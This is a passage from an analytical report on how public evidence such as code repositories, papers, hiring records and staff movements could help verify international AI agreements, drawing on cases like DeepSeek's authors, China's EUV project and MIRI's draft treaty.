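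Small oversights in a release may also disclose a model's name. OpenAI's August paper attributed its ten results to "an internal OpenAI model", but the metadata for the accompanying code included the name Astra, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). This was hardly a leak, because OpenAI itself linked the results to an internal version of Astra, but an analyst who had read only the abstract would have missed the name.

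| Material | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public repository | Methods, and the type of chip the code is written for | How many chips the developer has, and what it trained on them |
| Commit history (the record of changes) | When new names and features appeared in public | Work done before the code became public |
| Support code in a shared library | The architecture of a coming model | How the developer trained it and how capable it is |
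| Released weights | Number of parameters, architecture, similarity to other models | Training data, compute and failed experiments |

The dates in a commit history can be misleading. A developer can work in private for months and then upload everything as a single change, and the software lets developers set the date of a change. The date the hosting site received the code is more reliable, if the site makes it available.

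Released weights are probably the hardest of these to fake, because anybody can run them. Comparing them can also raise questions about where a model came from. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI compared Huawei's Pangu Pro model with one of Alibaba's and reported a correlation of 0.927 in a measure of their attention layers. The group concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's model. Huawei denied it, and critics doubted whether the measure could distinguish copying from ordinary similarity. If a state had declared such a model as trained from scratch, the comparison would have given inspectors reason to ask about its origin, but not enough evidence to decide whether the declaration was true.

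### Work in private repositories

Most of the code that trains frontier models stays in private repositories, where outsiders can see neither the code nor its history. GitHub, the largest hosting site, lets users choose to show how much private work they do without showing what it is. DeepSeek picked the five repositories it opened in 2025, and they mostly concern running models efficiently, so they are a poor guide to what else the company was trying.

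Even the public part of AI research is more than analysts could read. Stanford HAI counted about 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub in 2025. Only 206,880 of them had ten or more stars, which users give to projects they like, and a good many of the rest are personal experiments. Analysts need some way to narrow the list, but filtering by stars is risky because an obscure repository might be the one that matters.

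Location is another weak point of the index. Many Chinese developers use domestic sites such as Gitee and GitCode, which it does not cover. The index used to locate Chinese projects by internet address, but so many users hide their addresses that it now relies on what they write in their profiles. A user could therefore conceal a connection with a state laboratory by leaving the profile blank.

Because so much AI work is not public, a halt in updates to a public repository is about as uninformative as a company's low publication rate. The team may have stopped the project or moved it to a private copy before a product launch.

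### Sorting papers into categories

To compare papers with a declaration, someone has to assign each paper to a declared category. Software can identify AI papers in general reasonably well. James Dunham, Jennifer Melot and Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University reported in 2020 that their classifier had 83% precision and 85% recall. They trained it on the subject tags authors choose when posting a preprint, so the scores measure how well it reproduces those tags.

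Sorting papers into narrower topics is harder. Stanford HAI uses the CSO Classifier, which matches titles and abstracts against a list of about 15,000 computer science topics. In a 2019 test on 70 papers labelled by experts, its developers found a precision of about 73% and a recall of about 75%. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, so no classifier could have matched them all perfectly. The test was also small and predates the surge in papers on large language models.

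The broad topics in the index would be of little use in a declaration. The 195,890 machine-learning labels cover about 76% of the papers. The index gives machine learning a share of 37% because it counts the share of all labels, and a paper can have several. A state could truthfully declare "machine learning research", and that description would fit about three-quarters of the field.

When a rule covers a narrow category, the targets are again rare, and false flags can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a rule covered 1% of the 2024 papers, or about 2,580. A classifier that found 85% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would produce about 2,190 correct flags and 5,100 false ones. Analysts would have to read more than 7,000 papers, and the classifier would still miss nearly 400 that the rule covered.

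Even a careful human reader might not know how to classify some of the most important methods. Muon, one of the three main changes in DeepSeek's V4, began in 2024 as a method that Keller Jordan and others used to train small models as fast as possible. They described it in a blog post, so a search of journals and preprints would have missed it. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI showed that it also worked for large language models. Under a rule covering "methods for training frontier models", Jordan's work would not obviously have counted in 2024, and that work had not changed by the time DeepSeek adopted the method.

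A better way to train neural networks may improve a chatbot, a weather forecast and a system for finding tumours, and it may not have been tested on any of them. Nuclear analysts face a milder version of this problem with lasers and high-strength materials, which also have many uses. But an enrichment process has to separate isotopes, and a specialist can usually say whether a design would separate them.

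Classifying papers by how much computing their experiments used would avoid some of these arguments. A method tested with 10²⁵ operations is frontier research, whatever the paper's title. But the figure rarely appears in the abstract, which is the text most classifiers use, and the largest American developers have stopped publishing it for their main models.

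## Hiring, staff movements and joint work in AI

A company that stops publishing its methods still has to recruit people who understand them, and it usually does so in public. In January 2025 OpenAI advertised the first jobs on a new robotics hardware team, a few years after disbanding an earlier robotics group. Readers of the advertisements could tell that the company was returning to robotics without waiting for a paper.

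### What staffing records can show

Besides job advertisements, visa filings and company accounts also give information about staffing. US employers who want H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers must first tell the Department of Labor the job title, the pay and the work address, and the department publishes these filings. British company accounts normally give the average number of employees.

| Record | What an analyst can infer | Why the inference may be wrong |
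|---|---|---|
| Job advertisement | The employer wants skills in a new subject or at a new site | One advertisement may fill ten posts or none |
| Professional profile, such as a LinkedIn page | Who moved, when and from which employer | People write their own profiles, and some have none |
| Author's address on a paper | A change of employer, or joint work with another institute | The author may have moved again before the paper came out |
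| US visa filing | The type of work planned at a particular address | The employer may never make the hire, and US citizens do not appear |
| Company accounts and registers | Size, owners and registered address | Two firms at one address may only share an office block |

It is harder to tell from job advertisements whether a team is growing. A company with 1,000 staff that loses 15% of them a year has to hire 150 people a year to stay the same size. An analyst who counts 150 vacancies there can't tell whether the company is growing without using staff profiles or company accounts to find out how many people left.

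The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. An analyst could tell from this which company was gaining staff from the other, but not what the new arrivals would work on.

### PARAT and its gaps

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) released PARAT, the Private-Sector AI-Related Activity Tracker, in June 2024. The underlying dataset combines data on companies' papers, patents and workforce. It covers more than 670 companies, according to beSpacific's *Private-Sector AI Indicators Dataset*.

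The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains that, to match records to companies, staff looked up each company's identifiers in the source databases and wrote a search pattern for its various names. A paper counts for a company if any author lists the company as an affiliation. A paper by authors from Microsoft, Pfizer and a university counts once for Microsoft and once for Pfizer, so adding up the companies' totals would count it twice. Patents are counted by family, meaning all the filings on one invention.

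The commercial firm Revelio Labs collects public LinkedIn profiles and sorts people's jobs into 1,000 roles. CSET researchers picked out the roles that might involve AI, then defined a narrower group of "AI workers" by role and degree. Someone in a research job that requires a PhD counts only if their PhD relates to AI. This rule would apparently leave out many physicists, although several of Anthropic's founders trained in physics.

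PARAT has other limitations for checking a state's declaration. It lists each company under the country of its headquarters and includes many subsidiaries in the parent's totals, so work at an American company's laboratory in Beijing could appear under the United States. It also has no yearly workforce figures, so an analyst who wanted to see a team grow would have had to save older copies of the dataset.

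Coverage of workforce data is weakest in the countries where an inspectorate might need it most. China and Russia block LinkedIn, though a local version operated in China from 2021 to 2023, and the Emerging Technology Observatory advises "extreme caution" with workforce data from outside the United States. Its measure of recent patent growth typically covers a period three to six years in the past. The observatory has also warned against using PARAT alone to rank companies' AI capabilities.

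PARAT closed on 11 May 2026. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT* attributes the closure to the need to set priorities among a growing number of tools. The last version of the data, from October 2025, is still available, but its workforce figures date from late 2024. A verification body could hardly depend on a free tool that its makers may drop, and would probably have to maintain its own, as the IAEA does with OSIS.

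### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

Author lists can partly replace LinkedIn for tracing careers in China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's first five main papers. They started with 223 authors and used affiliations from OpenAlex, a free index of scientific publications. They report in their summary that 24% had ties to the United States, and that 63% of those had spent just one year there.

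Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution adds the papers on V3.2 and V4, which brings the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had worked only at Chinese institutions. The affiliations of the other 85 are unknown, so the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the 85 had worked only at Chinese institutions, to 65%, if all of them had.

Adding two papers to the sample would bring in new names even if DeepSeek had stayed the same size, so the rise from 223 to 356 does not measure how fast the company grew. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers. The "key team" in the first study also had 31 members, so these are presumably the same people. Some may no longer work at DeepSeek, because the company also credits former staff. Its R1 paper marks authors who had left with an asterisk, a detail that few employers publish.

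Eighty authors had a US affiliation at some point, and most of them are now in China. They are the most accomplished group in the study, averaging 4,108 citations each, while the median for all authors is 681. Some of this gap could be an error, because many Chinese scientists share the same name in Latin letters, and an index that merges two of them creates one author who looks more cited and more international. An inspector would want to check the most striking careers by hand.

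The study still shows how much a determined reader can learn about a company's staff from its papers, but it covers only people the company chose to name. If DeepSeek had a separate team on an undeclared project, its members could be missing from all seven lists.

### Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers

Joint papers are a second source of information on Chinese research, because each side's addresses and earlier work can be checked against the other's. Stanford HAI's 2023 index found about four times as many AI papers with American and Chinese co-authors in 2021 as in 2010, but the number grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021.

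WIRED found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS in 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. In 2024 there were 134 out of 4,497. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

An analyst can probably learn more from these collaborations about universities than about frontier developers, which would not share their most valuable work with a foreign partner. The counts also depend on how an American company's laboratory in China is classified. But a joint project can show which subjects a Chinese institute works on, as it can for a North Korean one.

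### Who joined OpenAI before o1

The papers published before o1 pointed towards step-by-step reasoning but not towards a particular product. OpenAI's recruitment provided some further evidence. In early 2023 the company hired Jason Wei, the lead author of a 2022 Google paper on prompting language models to write out their reasoning. In July 2023 it hired Noam Brown, who had built programs that played poker and the board game Diplomacy at a very high level.

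Brown said publicly that he wanted to make the methods behind such programs general. He noted that game-playing programs benefit from thinking before a move, and argued that much slower and more expensive answers might be worthwhile for important problems. Fourteen months later OpenAI released o1-preview, which put this idea into practice. Both men are listed as contributors to o1.

An analyst who believed Brown's posts would have got the general direction right more than a year early. His move alone would have been weaker evidence, since a poker expert might have come to work on games or negotiation. The posts did not show when a model would be ready or how well it would work.

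OpenAI was also hiring in other fields. Tim Brooks and William Peebles, who had worked on image generation, joined in 2023 and led the video model Sora, which OpenAI announced in February 2024. Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left after a year. Someone predicting OpenAI's research from all these hires would have made at least two good forecasts and one bad one, with little to tell them apart beforehand.

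### A secret project that recruited from ASML

The most informative recent case of deliberate concealment concerns machines for making AI chips. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported that a team of former engineers from ASML, the Dutch supplier, had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in a secure Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The machine generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

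The project hid its recruits as well as its machine. One engineer received an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus, and found former ASML colleagues there who were also using aliases. Recruiters favoured recently retired Chinese-born engineers, which would also have helped with secrecy because people don't expect a retired engineer's profile to list a new employer.

Reuters relied mainly on two unnamed people for its account of the prototype, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to its questions. According to Asia Times, a commentary in the state-aligned *Global Times* attacked the story's unnamed sources but did not deny that such a laboratory existed. The report is credible but not independently confirmed, because no outside expert has publicly examined the machine.

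Public records had already revealed much about China's wider EUV effort. Lin Nan, who had worked on light sources at ASML, returned to China in 2021. *Research Progress and Development Trend of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Source*, a review article by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), listed his new Shanghai addresses. In March 2025 a journal published an experiment in which his team converted 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. Zhang (2025) covered the result that April, identified Lin as a former ASML scientist and gave 5.5% as the level needed for commercial use. Lin's team also filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

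Recruitment was partly open too. In March 2025, an optics institute in Changchun offered lithography researchers with PhDs "uncapped" salaries and grants of up to 4 million yuan (about $560,000). Reuters' sources later said the same institute got the prototype's optics working. TrendForce (2025) recounts rumours from that March, based on images posted on X, that Huawei was testing EUV equipment in Dongguan, the city next to Shenzhen.

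An analyst could reasonably have concluded from all this that China had a well-funded EUV programme with at least one senior ASML veteran. Neither the papers nor the advertisements disclosed that a complete prototype existed, and specialists did not assume one did. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, apparently written in the autumn of 2025, noted that SiCarrier, a Huawei-linked firm, was hiring aggressively from foreign companies, but described EUV as "firmly out of reach". If Reuters' sources are right, the prototype had by then been running for months.

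Lin did not stop publishing either. On his page at Beihang University, where he moved in October 2025, he invites students to join his work on EUV light sources and lists papers from 2026. Asia Times points out that nothing public connects him with the Shenzhen laboratory. A search for scientists who had stopped publishing would not have found him, and it would have revealed little about retired engineers who had never published much.

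Staffing records were more useful once somebody had a name to search for. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company called Aishengna was making an older type of lithography machine. The company had 7 billion yuan in registered capital and no website. The source said Aishengna had absorbed the team of Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up. Corporate and recruitment records were consistent with this, showing that the two companies shared a Shanghai address. The shared address would have been easy to dismiss without the source's statement.

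### Travel limits on Chinese researchers

Conferences let outsiders learn where researchers work and ask them questions. China now appears to be limiting this contact for some AI researchers. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before travelling abroad. The report relies on unnamed sources and appears in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report.

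Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* then reported on 28 September that some spouses and children also needed approval. Officials had not confirmed either report. The State Council, China's cabinet, published separate rules on exit bans in July, and they took effect on 15 September. According to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the rules allow the authorities to stop people from leaving if they endanger the country's "industrial or technological security".

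The travel limits are reportedly meant to prevent leaks of technology rather than to hide the existence of projects, but they would still leave foreign analysts with less evidence. If fewer Chinese researchers visit foreign laboratories, joint papers will probably decline even where the research has not changed. An author's absence from a conference also becomes harder to interpret, since officials may have refused permission, the host country may have refused a visa, or the author may have chosen not to go.

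Bloomberg's sources said officials choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. An inspectorate could therefore learn a lot from the list of names, which gives the government a good reason to keep it secret.

### Privacy and suspicion by nationality

Tracking people from job to job raises legal and safety problems that counting chips does not. According to Reuters, European privacy law limits how far ASML can track its former employees. A verification body would need a legal basis to track people on a larger scale. The danger to scientists whom analysts name publicly is another reason to keep such records confidential.

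Nationality is a particularly poor filter. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. An alert based on Chinese origin would flag more than a third of these researchers, almost all of them presumably doing ordinary work. Career history does not predict people's choices well either. Among DeepSeek's authors, time spent in the United States did not predict whether they stayed.

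Lin's case shows how easily separate records can be wrongly linked. ASML disclosed in its 2022 annual report that a former employee in China had misappropriated data. Lin, the best-known ASML employee to have left for China, had worked for the company in the Netherlands, and Asia Times found no evidence that he was the employee in the report.

In January 2021 US prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, with concealing links to China in a grant application. They dropped the case a year later, after Department of Energy officials told them he had not been required to disclose those links. Article 18 produces the same kind of discrepancy in safeguards, where an entry is missing because it was never required. The IAEA asks the state about the discrepancy before drawing a conclusion, whereas Chen was arrested first.

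### Whether headcount still tracks effort

Analysts who estimate the size of a research programme from its staff assume that more research takes more people. Frontier AI developers increasingly use agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little help) to do some of their research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. It also reported that about 30,000 agents had run at once on one internal platform.

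A simple model shows what this could do to an estimate. Suppose a laboratory has *H* researchers, and AI does a share *s* of its research without taking up any of their time. Its output would then equal that of

*H* / (1 − *s*)

researchers working without AI. For 100 researchers, a share of 26% gives the output of 135, and a share of 80% gives the output of 500. An inspector who saw only the 100 profiles would miss the difference.

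The figure of 135 is not an estimate for Anthropic. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and the company used its own models to judge who had led each piece of work. The number of agents is even harder to convert into an equivalent number of researchers, because one agent may be solving a difficult problem while another waits for a test to finish.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests people still limit the pace. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Help Net Security (September 2026) reports that people at OpenAI had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. MIT Sloan (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI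 raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

Activity therefore seems to be growing much faster than finished work, and the number of skilled researchers probably still indicates something about what a laboratory can achieve. Comparisons of staffing over time are already less reliable. A developer whose headcount stayed level through 2026 may have run far more experiments in August than in February, and a fall in its vacancies could mean a smaller programme or a more automated one.

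Automation could also make a secret project easier to staff. The Shenzhen laboratory needed people who had built EUV machines before, and Reuters learned about the laboratory from people who knew the project. If agents took over most of the engineering in an AI project, its managers could recruit fewer people and issue fewer false identity cards, and fewer people could leak information. The project would still need chips and somewhere to run the agents.

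## How an AI agreement could use public evidence

An analyst who notices something odd in an AI developer's papers or recruitment can currently do little more than ask the company about it. Several researchers have proposed agreements under which governments could demand an answer. The proposals differ on how much public evidence would contribute.

### A public database for AI

Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She discusses three in detail.

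| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Whose cooperation it needs | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System (OSIS) | A public database of papers, patents, company announcements, news and chip shipments | Nobody's | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish more than they have to, such as summaries of their computing use | The developers' | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | Developers or data-centre operators confidentially report all their hardware | An international body with the power to require it | Low |

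Krawec judged the tools by their technical complexity, whether they need international cooperation, who would be willing to set them up, and how soon they could start. None of these criteria measures how many violations a tool would detect, so an "OSIS for AI" could deserve its high rating and still miss most of the research a treaty covered. Krawec expects its coverage to be "unavoidably incomplete" and recommends it mainly for following trends in model releases and reporting safety incidents.

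The rating also covers only the first step, building the database. Somebody would then have to maintain it, and PARAT's makers stopped maintaining their tracker after less than two years.

A bigger gap is that analysts would have no declarations to check against the database. Krawec suggests combining the database with voluntary disclosures and with outside measurements or inspections, which would roughly reproduce the IAEA's three streams of information. If a developer volunteered a list of its research projects, analysts could compare it with the developer's papers, but the developer could leave a project off the list without breaking any promise.

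### Public evidence in other proposals

Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods, but literature analysis is not among them. Governments could use five without the other state's permission: satellite and thermal imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three more are inspections, and the other two depend on changes to AI chips. Inspecting AI developers comes closest to reading papers. Inspectors would examine internal documents and training records, interview staff and possibly review code.

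Wasil and colleagues probably left publications out because they were looking for methods that could directly detect a hidden data centre or training run. But they also note that a state could avoid developer inspections by moving the work to an organisation that is not registered as an AI developer. A paper or job advertisement might reveal that organisation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The paper includes open-source information only as a "less robust" supplement. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so it does not cover a small team testing a new training method.

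*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives a larger role to evidence that a government can gather on its own. They argue that such evidence makes it harder for a state to get away with an incomplete declaration, for example one that omits a site. They mainly have satellite images and intelligence operations in mind, but the same reasoning applies to papers. They consider such evidence of limited use for rules about what a computer may run, because a state cannot reliably see the details of a rival's computations.

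The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has worked out rules for research in more detail. Its earlier work concentrated on hardware and models. Scher (2024) argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical tools that are not ready. The verification methods in MIRI's *Summary* of that report are mainly for tracking chips, detecting large training runs and evaluating finished models.

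Two years later, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogued 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research itself. Scher writes that the IAEA's analysis of scientific literature "can cleanly adapt" to public AI research, and expects it to work against "non-covert rulebreakers", such as people who publish banned research out of conviction. He relies more on whistleblowers and intelligence to find secret projects. He prefers to monitor known companies through automated review of their code and of how they use their AI models.

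The word "cleanly" seems optimistic, because Scher leaves open which research an agreement would restrict, and both software and human readers have trouble sorting AI papers into narrow categories.

### Restricted research in MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out the full text of a possible treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Article VIII would also restrict four kinds of research:

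- methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities or greatly reduce the computing it needs;
- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites or evade the limits on training;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. An international technical body would divide restricted research into controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited work.

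Each state would have to make its controlled research available to the technical body for review, which is close to a duty to declare it. Analysts could compare those records with the literature and look for gaps, as the IAEA does. No state would list prohibited research, however, because listing it would be an admission. A paper describing such research would itself be evidence of a violation.

The technical body could check compliance by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues used public evidence to estimate how many people this might involve. They added up the contributors that developers had named for six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. Anthropic and xAI publish too little about their contributors to be counted this way, so Scher and colleagues estimated a total of roughly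 5,000 across leading companies.

### A paper about a missing project

In this invented example, the draft treaty is in force. A company in one member state posts a preprint on a method that cuts the cost of training a general-purpose language model to a tenth. The project does not appear in the records the state has shared with the technical body.

An analyst would first have to determine whether the project belonged in the records, which could depend on when the work took place. The head of the technical body can immediately change what research is restricted if waiting would pose a security risk, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it. The company may therefore have finished its experiments before they became restricted, and preprints often don't say when experiments took place.

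Any member state could then raise a concern under Article XI. The other state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to provide clarification, whereas the IAEA's protocol sets no deadline for an answer. An independent researcher who found the preprint would have no right to raise a concern and would have to persuade a government to do so.

Under Article XI the state has to answer, and it would need the company's help. The draft requires each state to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers and punishes violations. The five-day deadline would have little effect unless national law also let this agency demand records quickly. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations keep meeting notes, code changes and computing logs, and give inspectors selected records on request. These records could support several innocent explanations.

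| The state's answer | Records that would support it | What might remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The team finished before the rule took effect | Dated code and computing logs | Whether the company continued the work afterwards |
| The project is in the records under another name | The existing entry and a staff list | Whether the entry describes the method accurately |
| The method was only for medical models | Training data and test results | Why the preprint describes a general-purpose model |
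| A partner ran the experiments abroad | Contracts and computer rental records | What the company's own staff contributed |

The draft makes each state responsible for the part of a project within its jurisdiction, so the last answer would not settle the matter. If a company in one country employs somebody in a second who uses chips in a third, all three states have duties.

### What inspectors could examine

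If the answer is unconvincing, the state that raised the concern can request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Once the Executive Council calls for one, the other state must give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both states must approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

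The council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this rule would let either country block inspections of its own laboratories, and together the two countries do most of the world's frontier research. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so it is hard to know how well the rule would work in a dispute between major powers.

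Interviews might get around a veto. The draft suggests that American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government watching for misconduct, though the observer might make the researcher less willing to talk. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA visits under the Additional Protocol as a precedent, but the protocol's lists of permitted activities do not mention interviews. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it explicitly allows inspectors to interview staff.

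The preprint could also help inspectors who monitor data centres. Under the draft, training runs above 10²² operations may use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors who had read the preprint would know which new method to look for in the code of those runs.

The company's original experiments may have been too small to monitor. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, of the innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of the innovations had required the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about 10²¹ operations, to develop. The draft treaty allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At the speed the treaty assumes, eight H100s would take about a day and a half to perform 10²¹ operations. A publication may be one of the few signs of research on this scale that outsiders can see.

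### Protecting trade secrets

The company would probably discuss its published method but resist showing inspectors its current code. A valuable training method may be a short piece of code that a visitor could remember, whereas someone who has seen a centrifuge hall still has to build the centrifuges.

Under the draft, inspectors must pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But another clause requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including declarations and inspection results. If a Japanese company's secret got into an inspection report, both governments would receive it. The best protection would be to keep the secret out of the report, and preferably out of the inspectors' sight.

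Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run but not enough to see exactly what tasks the computers are performing. This would work better for a limit on computing than for a limit on research, where inspectors need to know what the researchers were doing.

Harack and colleagues describe a technical way to check private code without showing it to the other side. Applied to the company in the example, it might work as follows:

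1. Whenever the company runs code, its computers calculate a short string from that code and give the string to the inspectorate. The string does not reveal the code.
2. After another state raises a concern, the company loads the code into a neutral data centre. Both sides have inspected the centre, and neither can take private data out of it.
3. The centre recalculates the string. A match shows that this is the same code the company ran earlier.
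4. A program that both sides have approved searches the code for the disputed method and releases only its finding.

A match would not show that the company had submitted all its code, so Harack and colleagues want the hardware in every relevant data centre to produce the strings automatically, under continuous monitoring. A company could still run small experiments on unmonitored chips. The researchers judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

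### When nobody has to answer

Without an agreement, the inquiry in this example would end with the first question, because the company could ignore the analyst's letter.

Baker and colleagues note that a verification system could presume that a party refusing to cooperate is breaking the rules, or make the refusal itself a violation. Either approach makes sense only if companies have a duty to answer, because AI companies often have commercial reasons for refusing to discuss unreleased work. Suppose that, without that duty, a company breaking the rules would refuse 95% of the time and an innocent one 90%. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, so a refusal would be almost no evidence of a violation.

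Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require documents from companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, and can fine those that do not comply. But the Act's definition of these models excludes any used only for research, development or prototyping before release, so the Commission would have difficulty using this power to ask about an experimental model described in a preprint.

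Developers could also promise to answer questions. Krawec suggests that they form a consortium and commit publicly to common standards of disclosure, though she thinks public pressure for fuller reports on each new model is more likely to succeed.

### The dispute over the nuclear model

Supporters of public evidence point out that collecting it is cheap and requires nobody's consent. Independent researchers could start before any treaty exists, and Krawec sees a database of this evidence as a check that does not depend on governments.

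Critics reply that nuclear safeguards are a poor model for AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in an article that Krawec cites, call nuclear non-proliferation the "wrong framework". Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container, but anyone with access to an algorithm can copy it, and hospitals and armies may use the same algorithm. Krawec answers that critics usually reject the IAEA as a whole, but some of its tools, including open-source analysis, do not depend on measuring nuclear material.

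Her answer is a good defence of building a database but a weaker one of the comparison, because the IAEA can check what it reads against declarations and inspections. In South Korea, open sources revealed only one of the undeclared experiments.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue more generally in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states need enough transparency to know that a rival is complying, but that this transparency may also expose the rival's military weaknesses. If no level of transparency can show compliance without exposing those weaknesses, states will prefer to keep arming. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

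Rivals can already read public papers, but a state that has to explain one may reveal confidential research. To show that an old preprint led to no further work, for example, a company might have to disclose what its researchers did next. A rival could even question a paper mainly to learn about the work that followed, so an agreement might need to limit questions as well as inspections.

Harack and colleagues regard this trade-off as the central political problem for some AI agreements, and their neutral data centre is meant to solve it. They accept that no real system will protect secrets perfectly. States would have good reason to wait until somebody had built such a centre and skilled attackers had failed to break into it.

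A database could also expose too much by combining scattered facts. One paper may reveal little about a laboratory, but a searchable record of its staff, chips and partners would be useful to a spy or a competitor's recruiter. The IAEA keeps OSIS internal, whereas Krawec wants the AI version to be public so that other researchers can use it.

### Would monitoring reduce publication?

Researchers may publish less if a paper can lead to an inspection, and the draft treaty forbids publishing prohibited research. Scher also suggests that high-risk organisations submit their results for review before publication. The inspectorate would then already know about most of their papers, so a literature search would mainly find work by people who had skipped the review.

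Scher offers an informal, admittedly speculative estimate that an agreement like MIRI's would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If publications fell by a similar amount, a laboratory that stopped publishing to hide its work would look like hundreds that had stopped to obey the law, and a gap like the one Flerov noticed would be weak evidence of secret research.

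An agreement that required states to report research without banning any would probably have a smaller effect. Frontier developers already hide their best methods from competitors. University groups might change their behaviour more, because a group unsure whether its work counted as controlled could avoid the question by not posting a preprint. Scher warns that governments could misuse the mechanisms to suppress legitimate research, or accidentally damage it with badly written rules.

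Negotiators could encourage publication by letting a public paper count as the declaration of the work it describes, so that researchers who publish have less paperwork. But every published project would then be declared automatically, so comparing publications with declarations would no longer show whether the declarations were complete.

### What governments had agreed by October 2026

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are to police themselves, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and is not legally enforceable. An auditor might well see research that a company never publishes, but the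 reported terms do not include declaring it to another government or an international body.

The United States and China have also agreed to hold talks on AI. The American announcement of 25 September included a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned a further exchange by November.

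The published accounts of the dialogue don't mention a duty to report research either. An American official could bring a puzzling Chinese preprint to one of these meetings, but the Chinese side would not have to explain it.
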